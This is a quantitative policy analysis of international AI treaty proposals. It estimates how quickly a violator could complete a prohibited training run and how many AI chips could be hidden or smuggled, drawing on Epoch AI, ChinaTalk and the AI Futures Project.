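| Proposal | Banned run (FLOP) | Monitored or licensed run (FLOP) | Banned speed (FLOP/s) | Monitored or licensed speed (FLOP/s) |
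|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 | None | 1.6 × 10^16 (16 H100s) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | 10^18 |

Koopmanschap and Barten list the 10^25 figure from Al Ramiah and colleagues as a ban, but Al Ramiah and colleagues' paper mentions it as a typical initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny.

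A breakout time for "a prohibited run" is meaningless without the compute limit, because the bans' limits, and so the breakout times, differ by a factor of a thousand. The 10,000 H100-equivalents in the example would pass 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours, 10^25 in 12 days and 10^27 in a little over three years.

Limits on computing speed provide much of the lead time. A single cluster just small enough to escape monitoring or licensing would need about two years to reach Scher and colleagues' ban threshold, over 30 years to reach Aguirre's and over 300 to reach Miotti's. But under the two higher bans, a licensed party could lawfully train almost up to 10^27 FLOP, and so would begin any violation with a far more capable model than under Scher and colleagues' ban.

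Scher and colleagues try to close two loopholes in these numbers. A violator could split a job among many small clusters, so their draft treats chips as one cluster if they share a workload or if the links between them exceed 25 gigabits per second in total. A violator could also change the number format, so the draft counts both raw operations and their 16-bit equivalent and applies the higher figure.

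None of these limits is a significant quantity in the IAEA's sense, because none corresponds to a known capability. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 because they expected models below it to be safe with the algorithms of 2025, and they wanted a margin for progress. They set the monitoring level at 10^22 partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. They set the hardware limit at sixteen H100s because few individuals own that many and a lower limit would be harder to enforce. These are reasonable grounds for a rule, but some of them concern convenience rather than danger.

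Crossing the lowest limit would also change little by itself, unlike building a first bomb. By Scher and colleagues' count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and had openly released many of them. A violator who used the same methods and stopped at 4 × 10^24 FLOP might have a model no better than DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download.

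The 10^24 limit works better as an alarm than as a counterpart to the significant quantity, because a secret run of that size shows that a party has chips it should have declared and is willing to use them. A counterpart would have to be tied to a named capability and a date. It might be the least compute needed, with the methods known in 2026, to train a model that can automate AI research, but nobody knows that figure.

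### Capability without a large run

Critics object that training compute is a poor proxy for capability because a violator can gain capability without a large run. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that a model's total training FLOP is too weak an indicator of compliance to protect against covert development.

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement limits post-training of models that predate it to 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that escapes monitoring, would pass that limit in about ten weeks, compared with two years to pass the 10^24 FLOP limit for a new model. The violator would need only those chips and a strong released model.

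A developer can also improve results with extra inference compute, by letting a model reason for longer or running many copies on the same problem. This compute doesn't add to the training total because it doesn't change the weights. Scher and colleagues cite OpenAI's o-series models as an early sign that capability may come to depend less on large training runs.

In distillation, engineers train a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one, and the small model's run may stay below a limit that the larger model's run far exceeded. Someone who steals a model's weights does not need to train it at all. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* finds no obvious nuclear parallel to the public release of weights, which also lets a person with moderate expertise skip the expensive run.

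Distillation and theft weaken the case for compute limits less than they first seem to, because they mostly spread capabilities that a large run has already produced. If no dangerous model exists when the agreement begins, and large runs then stop, there will be no dangerous model to steal or distill. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan depends on this. They write that once a model exists that could cause catastrophe when someone runs it, governments have to control inference as well as training. Each further year of unrestricted training makes it more likely that such a model will exist before an agreement begins. Post-training, longer inference and better algorithms are more serious problems because they can produce capabilities beyond those of existing models.

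Supporters of compute limits reply that the parties can lower them over time. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil under which the parties would meet at least once a year to review the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold whenever a model reaches a known level on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models needed. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it, so either country could end a reduction that hurt its own programme.

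Lowering the limits would soon make much ordinary research illegal and require inspectors to find far smaller facilities. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the ban threshold would have to fall from 10^24 FLOP to 10^22 FLOP, their present monitoring threshold, in a little over four years. A proportional cut would reduce the 16-H100 limit to a fraction of one chip. Sudden advances are worse because they leave less time to adjust. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute requirement about sevenfold on its own.

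The parties could add other rules. Scher and colleagues would allow monitored runs to use only approved training methods and would ban some research. *A Narrow Path* would require a licence for modifications that make a model more capable. Research bans might slow the fall in compute requirements, but Scher and colleagues admit that such bans are normally a bad idea. Enforcing the bans would involve interviewing scientists and gathering intelligence on their work.

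### Matching the points to the decision

A workable rule is to measure breakout time from the first step the violator still has to take to the last moment when the planned response could still keep the violator from getting what it wants.

For a state that has declared all its chips and might move some to a secret site, the period to measure starts when the chips are diverted. For a state that may already have a hidden site with chips and power, it starts with the main run, or with any experiments the state still has to do first. If the response is to destroy the chips or switch them off, the period ends when the weights are finished, which in the example is five months after the main run begins. If the response is to resume one's own development, the period can end later, when the violator's lead would become decisive. For deciding when a run broke the agreement, the right end point is when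 it crosses the FLOP limit.

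## Calculating breakout time from chips and training compute

For a violator that already has its chips, power and methods in place, most of the breakout time is the length of the training run. The basic formula is:

run time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform each second. Utilisation is the share of that peak used for useful training. It is always well below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

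Suppose an H100 has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and runs at 40 percent utilisation. It then performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 a day. Ten thousand H100s perform 3.5 × 10^23 a day, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 289 days.

### Checking the speed and utilisation

The peak speed is accurate for 16-bit arithmetic, for which Scher and colleagues give 990 trillion operations per second. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise.

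Utilisation varies more. Scher and colleagues use 50 percent with 8-bit arithmetic, values they call "realistic but optimistic". Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses 30 percent, also with 8-bit arithmetic, for Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta, one of the largest existing sites.

These choices change the 289-day estimate. At 30 percent utilisation, the same run takes 386 days in 16-bit arithmetic and 193 days in 8-bit. At 50 percent in 8-bit, it takes 116 days. The 18-month project described above used this fastest speed, which is why its main run took just under four months. The 40 percent figure in 16-bit is therefore on the slow side for a skilled violator, and calculating only that case could overestimate the warning time.

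The table uses the 40 percent figure.

| Training compute (FLOP) | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10^25 | 289 days | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10^26 | 7.9 years | 289 days | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10^27 | 79 years | 7.9 years | 289 days | 29 days |

The shortest times are not realistic, because a training run consists of steps that have to happen in order. By Epoch AI's figures, training DeepSeek-V3, an openly released model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and about 235,000 updates to its weights. On a million H100s, the formula gives about two hours for that run, or a thirtieth of a second per update. In each thirtieth of a second, the chips would have to process 63 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) and combine the results, which is probably impossible. Epoch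 AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data between chips becomes the main constraint at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, which is more than any run in the table uses.

Most of the short times involve more chips than a violator could easily hide, so they matter mainly for overt breakout. Epoch AI estimates the Atlanta site's theoretical training speed at about 3 × 10^20 useful operations per second. At that speed, the site would finish a 10^26-operation training run in under four days.

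### Why the limit is sixteen chips

The formula also shows how Scher and colleagues' limit on unmonitored clusters fits their limits on training compute. At 40 percent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, sixteen H100s need 18 days to reach the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach the ban at 10^24. At the faster 8-bit speed, they need a week and two years, respectively.

On either calculation, the owner of a small cluster could exceed the lower limit within weeks, and detecting this would require other evidence. A single small cluster could not practically exceed the higher limit, but a hundred working together would perform 10^24 FLOP in 18 days if linking them did not slow them down.

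### Training across several sites

Training across several sites is harder because chips ordinarily combine their results after every batch of data, which requires very fast connections. A method called DiLoCo reduces this traffic by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites merge their changes. Epoch AI reports that DiLoCo's developers used up to 500 steps between merges, which cut traffic about 500-fold with only a small loss of performance.

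The loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute, so the violator needs 1.5 times as much for the same result. The 289-day run would take 434 days if the violator split its 10,000 chips among eight sites. For 10,000 sites, Epoch AI gives a factor of six, which it calls a naive extrapolation. This matches multiplying by 1.5 each time the number of sites grows eightfold. By the same rule, the 100 clusters of 16 chips each would need about 44 days instead of 18.

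The penalty may be smaller than this when a run is split across only a few sites. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) reports that models with 4 billion and 10 billion weights did better with DiLoCo than with ordinary training, while communication fell more than a hundredfold. But frontier models are far larger, and a good result in one configuration does not show that a run over thousands of sites would do as well.

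The largest active network that Epoch AI found in late 2025 performed about 9 × 10^17 useful operations per second over the internet, equal to about 2,250 H100s at 40 percent utilisation. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP would take three and a half years, but 10^24 would take only 13 days. Splitting a run is therefore a serious way around the lowest proposed limits but a much weaker way around the highest. To counter it, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) amends the draft to limit an unmonitored cluster's memory as well as its speed. A violator would then need more sites for the same run, which would cost more and involve more people who might report it.

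### Experiments, failed runs and post-training

The formula covers only the final run, which accounts for a small part of what a developer spends on computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, basic research and producing artificial training data. The estimate covers one company in one year and relies partly on press reports, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports the same pattern at other AI laboratories.

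If a violator needed ten times the compute of its final run, the project on 10,000 chips would take almost eight years instead of 289 days. For most purposes, this tenfold multiple is an upper estimate. OpenAI's spending covered several models and research into untried methods, whereas a violator could copy proven ones. Epoch AI notes that a competitor who learns from the leaders could reproduce their results for a fraction of the original cost. Lawful experiments done before the violation also don't add to the breakout time. If the remaining experiments used as much compute as the final run, the project would take 579 days.

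Developers save copies of the weights during training, so a hardware fault usually destroys only the work done since the last copy. A mistake in the design or the data is worse, because the violator may have to start again. If it discovers such a mistake halfway through the 289-day run and has to restart, it loses 145 days.

Post-training has usually needed little compute compared with the main training run, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says it can improve a model significantly at low cost. But the number of operations is a poor guide to how long post-training takes. Reinforcement learning is the form of post-training that rewards a model's successful attempts at a task. While generating attempts, chips have to wait for data from memory, which lowers their utilisation. If post-training required 10^25 FLOP, 10,000 chips would finish in 29 days at 40 percent utilisation but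 in 116 days at 10 percent.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

These times assume the methods available when the run starts. Algorithmic progress shortens them, and a newer model can outperform an older one that used more compute. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t*. Researchers disagree widely about how fast algorithms improve.

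The most cited estimate, which Scher and colleagues use, is that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold each year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predict the next word in two standard collections of text. They fitted a statistical model that separates the effect of more compute from the effect of better methods, and found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months (95 percent confidence interval: 5 to 14 months). This is a 2.8-fold reduction each year, which people usually round to three.

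*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites two similar figures alongside this one before questioning them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold. The other figure, about threefold, is based on the falling price of using open models, so it reflects the cost of running models more than of training them.

The threefold estimate predates most of the recent gains from post-training, and predicting text is not the capability that worries governments. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used tests of tasks such as mathematics and programming instead. Most such tests are useful for only a year or two before models score near the maximum. The researchers therefore combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, and related a model's place on it to its training compute:

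C = k log F + b

C is the model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the gain in capability from extra compute, and b is the quality of its methods and data. Models in the same family share the same methods, so comparing small and large ones gives an estimate of k. Across three of Meta's Llama families, the average estimate was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer can therefore reach the same capability a year later with about one-sixth of the compute, since e^(0.297/0.168) is about six.

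This estimate depends heavily on k, which comes from only twelve models. The first two Llama families imply yearly reductions of about fivefold and fourfold, but the third implies twentyfold. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. Their overall range runs from onefold (no progress) to fiftyfold, and they had to assume that better methods help equally at every scale.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes a more direct approach. For each of a series of scores on a widely used index of AI capability, it lists the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them. The median line implies that the compute needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of 16 each year, and an average using the paper's own weights implies a factor of about 60.

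These numbers measure catch-up, or how quickly others can reproduce a capability after someone first achieves it. Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier because followers know the goal is possible and can train on the leading model's outputs. In one example from the post, a small model in Alibaba's Qwen series outscored a larger one released seven and a half months earlier, using about a tenth as much training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall fortyfold in a year.

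Critics commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* called its method unreliable. The trend lines for different scores imply yearly reductions in compute ranging from twofold to about 30,000-fold, and choosing the model with the lowest compute at each score favours models whose compute has been underestimated. Developers may also have tuned newer models for the tests. The researcher replied that removing the models one critic suspected made little difference, and personally estimated a twentyfold yearly reduction, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 200-fold. The same critic agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up progress.

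The next table shows how long the 289-day run would take under each estimate if the violator started a year later with the same 10,000 chips and sought the same capability.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute | Run time after one year | Run time across the stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No progress | None | 289 days | – |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 3× | 96 days | 55–160 days |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | About 6× | 48 days | 6–289 days |
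| MIRI researcher, median | 16× | 18 days | – |
| MIRI researcher, weighted average | About 60× | 5 days | – |
| MIRI researcher, personal estimate | 20× | 14 days | 1–145 days |

Which row applies depends on what the violator wants. The catch-up rates are the better guide if it wants to reproduce a model that others have already built and made available. The three- to sixfold estimates are more suitable if the agreement took effect before anyone built the dangerous model, because the violator then has no such model to learn from.

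### The gain from waiting

When methods are improving, a violator can sometimes finish sooner by starting later. Suppose a run would take R years if it began today, and improving methods steadily shorten that time by a factor of e^g per year. If the violator waits S years to start, it finishes S + R·e^(−gS) years from now. It finishes soonest by starting when the run would take 1/g years, so waiting helps only if R is greater than 1/g.

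At a threefold yearly reduction, 1/g is about 332 days, which is longer than the violator's 289-day run, so it should start at once. At a sixfold reduction, 1/g is 204 days, so the violator should wait 71 days and would finish on day 275, two weeks earlier than if it had started immediately. At a sixtyfold reduction, it should wait 105 days and would finish on day 194.

Waiting saves more time on long runs. Sixteen H100s need five years to perform 10^24 FLOP. If the compute needed for the run fell threefold each year, the owner would finish in about two and a half years by waiting 18 months and then training for 11 months. The run would then need less than 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the ban threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft, although it would still need approval.

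*The Longest Training Run*, an analysis by Epoch AI, derived the same rule for a company that wants the best model by a fixed date. With improvements in hardware alone, the best length for a run was about three and a half years. Epoch AI later included yearly gains of threefold from better methods and 1.35-fold from cheaper computing, which shortened the best length to 8.6 months (confidence interval 6.1 to 14.2 months). A violator that cannot replace its hidden chips gains only from better methods, so the 11-month figure is a better estimate for it.

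Where the first table lists breakout times of many years, those times are therefore too long if methods keep improving and the violator can obtain the new ones. Waiting to start a run helps the violator much less if it can adopt new methods partway through, and not at all if research has stopped.

### Would progress continue if research were restricted?

Every estimate comes from a period when companies could do research freely and had more compute each year, so none measures progress under an agreement that limited both. There are several reasons to expect slower progress under such an agreement.

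Many algorithmic improvements matter mainly in large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) contrasts a 22,000-fold gain over a decade, a figure it attributes to earlier work by Ho and colleagues, with a gain of perhaps only twentyfold for runs of 10^16 FLOP. These gains average 2.7-fold and 1.35-fold a year. Runs of 10^16 FLOP are a million times smaller than the lowest limit in Scher and colleagues' draft, so the slower rate would not apply directly. But the comparison suggests that progress measured at the frontier may overstate what researchers would achieve with small runs.

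Finding algorithmic improvements also takes compute. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argued that most past clever ideas depended on cheaper computing, because researchers found them by trial and error. OpenAI's heavy spending on experiments is consistent with this. A cap on training runs would make many such experiments illegal, and hidden chips used for experiments are not available for the main run.

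However, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the measured gains may come from better training data, not new algorithms. Preparing data may need fewer large runs and attract less attention than algorithm research, and a ban on that research alone would not stop it. Scher and colleagues' draft addresses this by allowing monitored runs to use data selection and data generation, among other methods, only with approval. A government willing to hide chips could also hide a research programme and its progress from the other parties.

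Well-enforced restrictions therefore seem likely to slow progress to less than threefold a year, but not to stop it. If they cut the yearly reduction from threefold to about 1.7-fold, progress would take twice as long. The 289-day run would still shrink to 167 days after one year and 56 days after three.

Progress may also come in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 percent of the gains at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, to a single change, the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If a secret programme found another improvement as large as the sevenfold saving usually credited to the transformer, the 289-day run would fall to about 40 days, perhaps without anyone outside the programme noticing.

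### Which inputs matter most

The formula only multiplies and divides, so a twofold error in any input changes the calculated breakout time by a factor of two. The most uncertain inputs therefore matter most. The table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their values from the 289-day case. The tenfold ranges for chips and training compute are illustrative.

| Input | Range | Resulting time |
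|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 100,000 to 1,000 | 29 days to 7.9 years |
| Training compute for the capability | 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP | 29 days to 7.9 years |
| Preparatory experiments | None to nine times the main run | 289 days to 7.9 years |
| Algorithmic progress over one year | 60× to none | 5 to 289 days |
| Speed and utilisation | 50% in 8-bit to 30% in 16-bit | 116 to 386 days |
| Number of sites | One to eight | 289 to 434 days |

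The errors can also compound. Two violators might each have 10,000 H100-equivalents and seek a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. If the first trains at the fast 8-bit speed, needs no further experiments and benefits from one year of sixfold progress, it would finish in 19 days. If the second trains at the slowest speed, splits its chips among eight sites and uses as much compute for experiments as for the main run, it would need more than three years.

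More careful engineering estimates would narrow this range only a little. Chip speed, utilisation and the penalty for splitting training across a few sites together account for about a fivefold difference, while the number of chips, the compute required for the feared capability and the rate of algorithmic progress are each uncertain by a factor of ten or more. Even a correct estimate would need regular revision, because if the compute required fell threefold each year, the estimate would be nine times too long after two years.

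## Estimating hidden computing capacity

In a covert breakout, the violator tries to hide how many chips it has. Outsiders can still estimate the maximum, because AI chips come from a few factories and each chip had a buyer. They can add up the chips produced, subtract those they can account for, and treat the rest as the most that anyone could be hiding.

### The accounting method

The basic sum is:

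unexplained remainder = chips produced − chips retired − chips traced to an owner or site

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press findings that Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China in breach of US export controls, or they may have been in storage or at places Nvidia did not catalogue. Epoch AI's model allows the number diverted to be as low as zero.

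A worldwide remainder is ambiguous in the same way, because it includes chips in warehouses, universities and unsurveyed small firms, as well as chips that were scrapped without a record. A remainder of a million chips could therefore include no hidden chips.

The remainder is also a small difference between large numbers, so modest errors in those numbers can be larger than the remainder itself. Suppose analysts believe factories have produced 20 million H100-equivalents, owners have scrapped 1 million, and 18.5 million are at known addresses. The remainder is half a million. If the production figure could be 5 percent too high or too low, the remainder could be anything from 1.5 million to minus half a million, and a negative remainder means at least one input is wrong.

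Production is the easiest term to check. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips, and that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging used for the best of those chips. Inspectors could compare a chip designer's reported output with the memory and packaging it bought.

Retired chips are harder to account for because they can still be used. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that a chip is useful for frontier training for roughly four years. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese buyers legally acquired about 198,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips between 2020 and 2022, equivalent to about 62,000 H100s. Excluding these chips because of their age would ignore enough capacity to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about 46 days, at the speed and utilisation assumed for the 289-day run above. It is safer to subtract only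 chips shown to be destroyed or broken. ChinaTalk subtracts none, so its totals are somewhat too high.

### Why small percentages matter

The next table uses the same speed and a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents.

| Share hidden | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 145 days | 1,450 days |
| 1% | 200,000 | 14 days | 145 days |
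| 5% | 1 million | 3 days | 29 days |

Even an exceptionally thorough audit that accounted for 99 percent of the world's chips could miss enough of them to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in under five months. If the audit accounted for 99.9 percent, the same run would take about four years on the missing chips.

The same hidden percentage also amounts to more chips every year. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an earlier projection by the AI Futures Project, projects that the world stock will grow 2.25-fold a year to 100 million H100-equivalents in December 2027. One percent of that is a million, so the 145 days would fall to 29 even if the audit were just as good.

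### What Epoch AI could trace

Public data links far less than 99 percent of AI chips to their owners. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown ones, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner.

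Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents, the unit ChinaTalk uses when it gives Epoch AI's world total as 20 million. ChinaTalk counts more than 4 million chips that China has acquired through legal imports and domestic production alone, several times the 1.12 million in Epoch AI's data. Most of those chips are slow, and together they equal about 1.4 million H100s, which is much closer to Epoch AI's figure. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with export controls, has about 15 percent of an H100's speed, while the newer B200 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100. A warehouse of 10,000 chips could therefore hold 1,500 H100-equivalents if they were H20s, or 25,000 if they were B200s.

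Tracing chips to buildings is much harder than tracing them to owners. Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house only 15 percent of the total, although it looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which compiled public data on more than 500 systems, estimates that its dataset captures 10 to 20 percent of the total. About 17 million H100-equivalents have therefore not been traced to a site, and about 4.5 million have not been traced to a named owner. The second figure falls to 3.4 million if the chips attributed to China are counted as explained.

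Even the smallest of these figures would be enough chips to perform 10^27 FLOP in under nine days. Nobody has suggested that all those chips are in one secret project, but public data cannot rule out a hidden stock of several hundred thousand. Parties to an agreement would have better data, since they could require declarations and see chip companies' sales records.

### Chips smuggled into China

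The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Those controls provide the best available evidence of how many chips can go missing while a government is trying to track them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, or about 3 percent of the world stock, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

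Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. One starts from chips that left the legitimate supply chain. Indictments and press investigations describe about a dozen cases totaling some 282,000 H100-equivalents, with two cases accounting for almost nine-tenths of the total. Epoch AI discounted the total for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, then scaled it up for smuggling that never came to light. It assumed that between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling had come to light, with a median of 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

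The other estimate starts from the market inside China, where reporters have interviewed sellers. The researchers multiplied the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sold in a year (204 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who didn't use a middleman. This gave a median of 700,000 chips, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The combined interval is narrower than either separate interval because the researchers averaged the two simulations. That narrowing is justified if the errors are independent, but the two methods use some of the same press reports and may count some of the same chips, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

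ChinaTalk's own estimate is 452,000, with an interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million. It is not an independent check either, because it and Epoch AI's resale method both build on work by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A single discovery can also change the estimate considerably. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware.

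A project that controlled every smuggled chip could perform 10^27 FLOP in 100 days under Epoch AI's low estimate of smuggled computing capacity, 44 days under its median estimate and 18 days under its high estimate.

### From smuggled chips to a hidden cluster

No single project controls all of these chips, however, and many are not hidden from the Chinese government. Epoch AI notes that reselling export-controlled chips is legal within China. The Decoder describes a Bloomberg investigation that found 39 planned data centres in Xinjiang and Qinghai whose project documents listed more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. The documents did not explain how the owners would get them. Buckley and Barnes, in *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal*, cite current and former officials of other governments who say that China's Ministry of State Security helps companies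 acquire and smuggle chips.

A Chinese government that meant to comply with an agreement could use what its officials know to find many of the smuggled chips and declare them, which would remove them from the hidden total. If it meant to cheat, it would know which chips were missing from American records and could take those first. But their owners bought them for commercial work and would notice if the state took them.

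The chips are also scattered. CNAS (2025), the think tank whose work both estimates build on, describes one order of 2,400 H100s worth $120 million, which is large for this trade. At the small end, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months.

A training run takes longer when the chips are split across many sites. If the 115,000 chips in the Bloomberg investigation were all H100s in one place, they would need about 250 days to perform 10^27 FLOP. If they were divided among 39 sites, they would need about 17 months, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the penalty for splitting a run. The violator would also need fast enough connections between the sites and the cooperation of all 39 operators.

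A more useful estimate therefore multiplies the number of smuggled chips by the fraction that a secret project could gather. A project that gathered a tenth of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips would have 66,000 H100-equivalents and would need 439 days to perform 10^27 FLOP, or 44 days for 10^26. Nobody has measured this fraction, and it affects the estimate as much as the number of smuggled chips does.

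### Comparing a declaration with an outside estimate

At the start of an agreement, each party would declare its chips, and the others would check the declaration against their own figures. ChinaTalk's estimates for China show how precise such a check could be using public information.

| Source of capacity | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
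| Smuggled imports | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second analyst at ChinaTalk made a separate estimate based on the needs of China's AI models and also arrived at about 2.8 million. This agreement makes the total more credible, but it provides little evidence about whether a few hundred thousand chips are missing.

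The first three rows, which cover chips inside China, add up to about 1.8 million. A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025 (a petaFLOP/s is 10^15 operations per second). If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals 1.6 million H100s, which is 200,000 below the total from the table. If it is for 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 is twice as fast, it equals 800,000 H100s, which is a million below the total. A declaration would have to list chips by model and quantity to avoid this ambiguity.

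### The Plan A estimate

The AI Futures Project has directly estimated how much computing capacity a determined government could hide. In its Plan A scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, the year of the agreement. Astral Codex Ten reports that the project expects the parties to track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent would be about 3 million H100-equivalents.

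The project's supplement on covert projects estimates that if China began competently diverting chips a year before the deal, it could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This 80 percent interval equals 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The median when the scenario came out was about 1.5 million, before any allowance for later detection. The branch of the scenario that follows a Chinese covert project assumes about 500,000.

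The 98.5 percent figure is therefore a bad case for the inspectors, near the top of the range. Astral Codex Ten applies it once to all existing chips and once to China's alone, and the choice changes how long a prohibited run would take. If China held an eighth of the world's chips, about its present share by ChinaTalk's estimate, the remaining 1.5 percent of its own chips would be 375,000, enough for 10^27 FLOP in 77 days. With 1.5 percent of the world's chips, the same run would take about ten days, but China would have to hide 12 percent of its own chips to have that many.

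The estimate is low because it assumes that the companies that design and make AI chips open their customer records, that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently both before and after the deal, and that the violator has only a year to prepare. It counts a project as detected only when the evidence is unambiguous, so the United States might strongly suspect a project that the estimate treats as undetected.

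Chip smuggling to date suggests that the second assumption is hard to meet. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips, about 3 percent of the world stock, is already twice the top of Plan A's range. The comparison is not exact, since smugglers had about two years and most of their chips went to ordinary customers. Still, Plan A's range looks too low for an agreement that began with today's controls. The AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

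### Objections to Plan A's conclusion

Astral Codex Ten reports that, by the project's calculation, a covert effort with 1.5 percent of the world's computing capacity would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. A reader of the scenario was baffled that the covert effort would need ten years to do one year of work, since the agreement takes full effect about a year before companies would otherwise have built superintelligence.

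The project replied that computing capacity drives progress and that the secret project has very little of it. In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research and development, while the secret project has 500,000. At equal efficiency, the secret project would need 200 years to do what 100 million chips do in one.

Two hundred years is far more than a decade, so the project depends on the violator becoming much more efficient as it goes. The time required is sensitive to the rate of improvement. If the efficiency of the violator's methods improves steadily by a factor of e^g each year, the work takes T years, where (e^(gT) − 1)/g = 200. With a 1.6-fold improvement each year, T is just under ten years. With the threefold improvement that researchers usually cite, it is about five years, or about four if the violator has 1.5 million chips.

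The reader also objected that Plan A's publication rule would give new methods to secret developers. The project answered that Plan A aims to get most of its progress from larger training runs, because methods spread to secret developers and chips do not. This defence holds only if companies find few important new methods in a decade of well-funded research. If they find many, secret developers could do far more with the same number of hidden chips.

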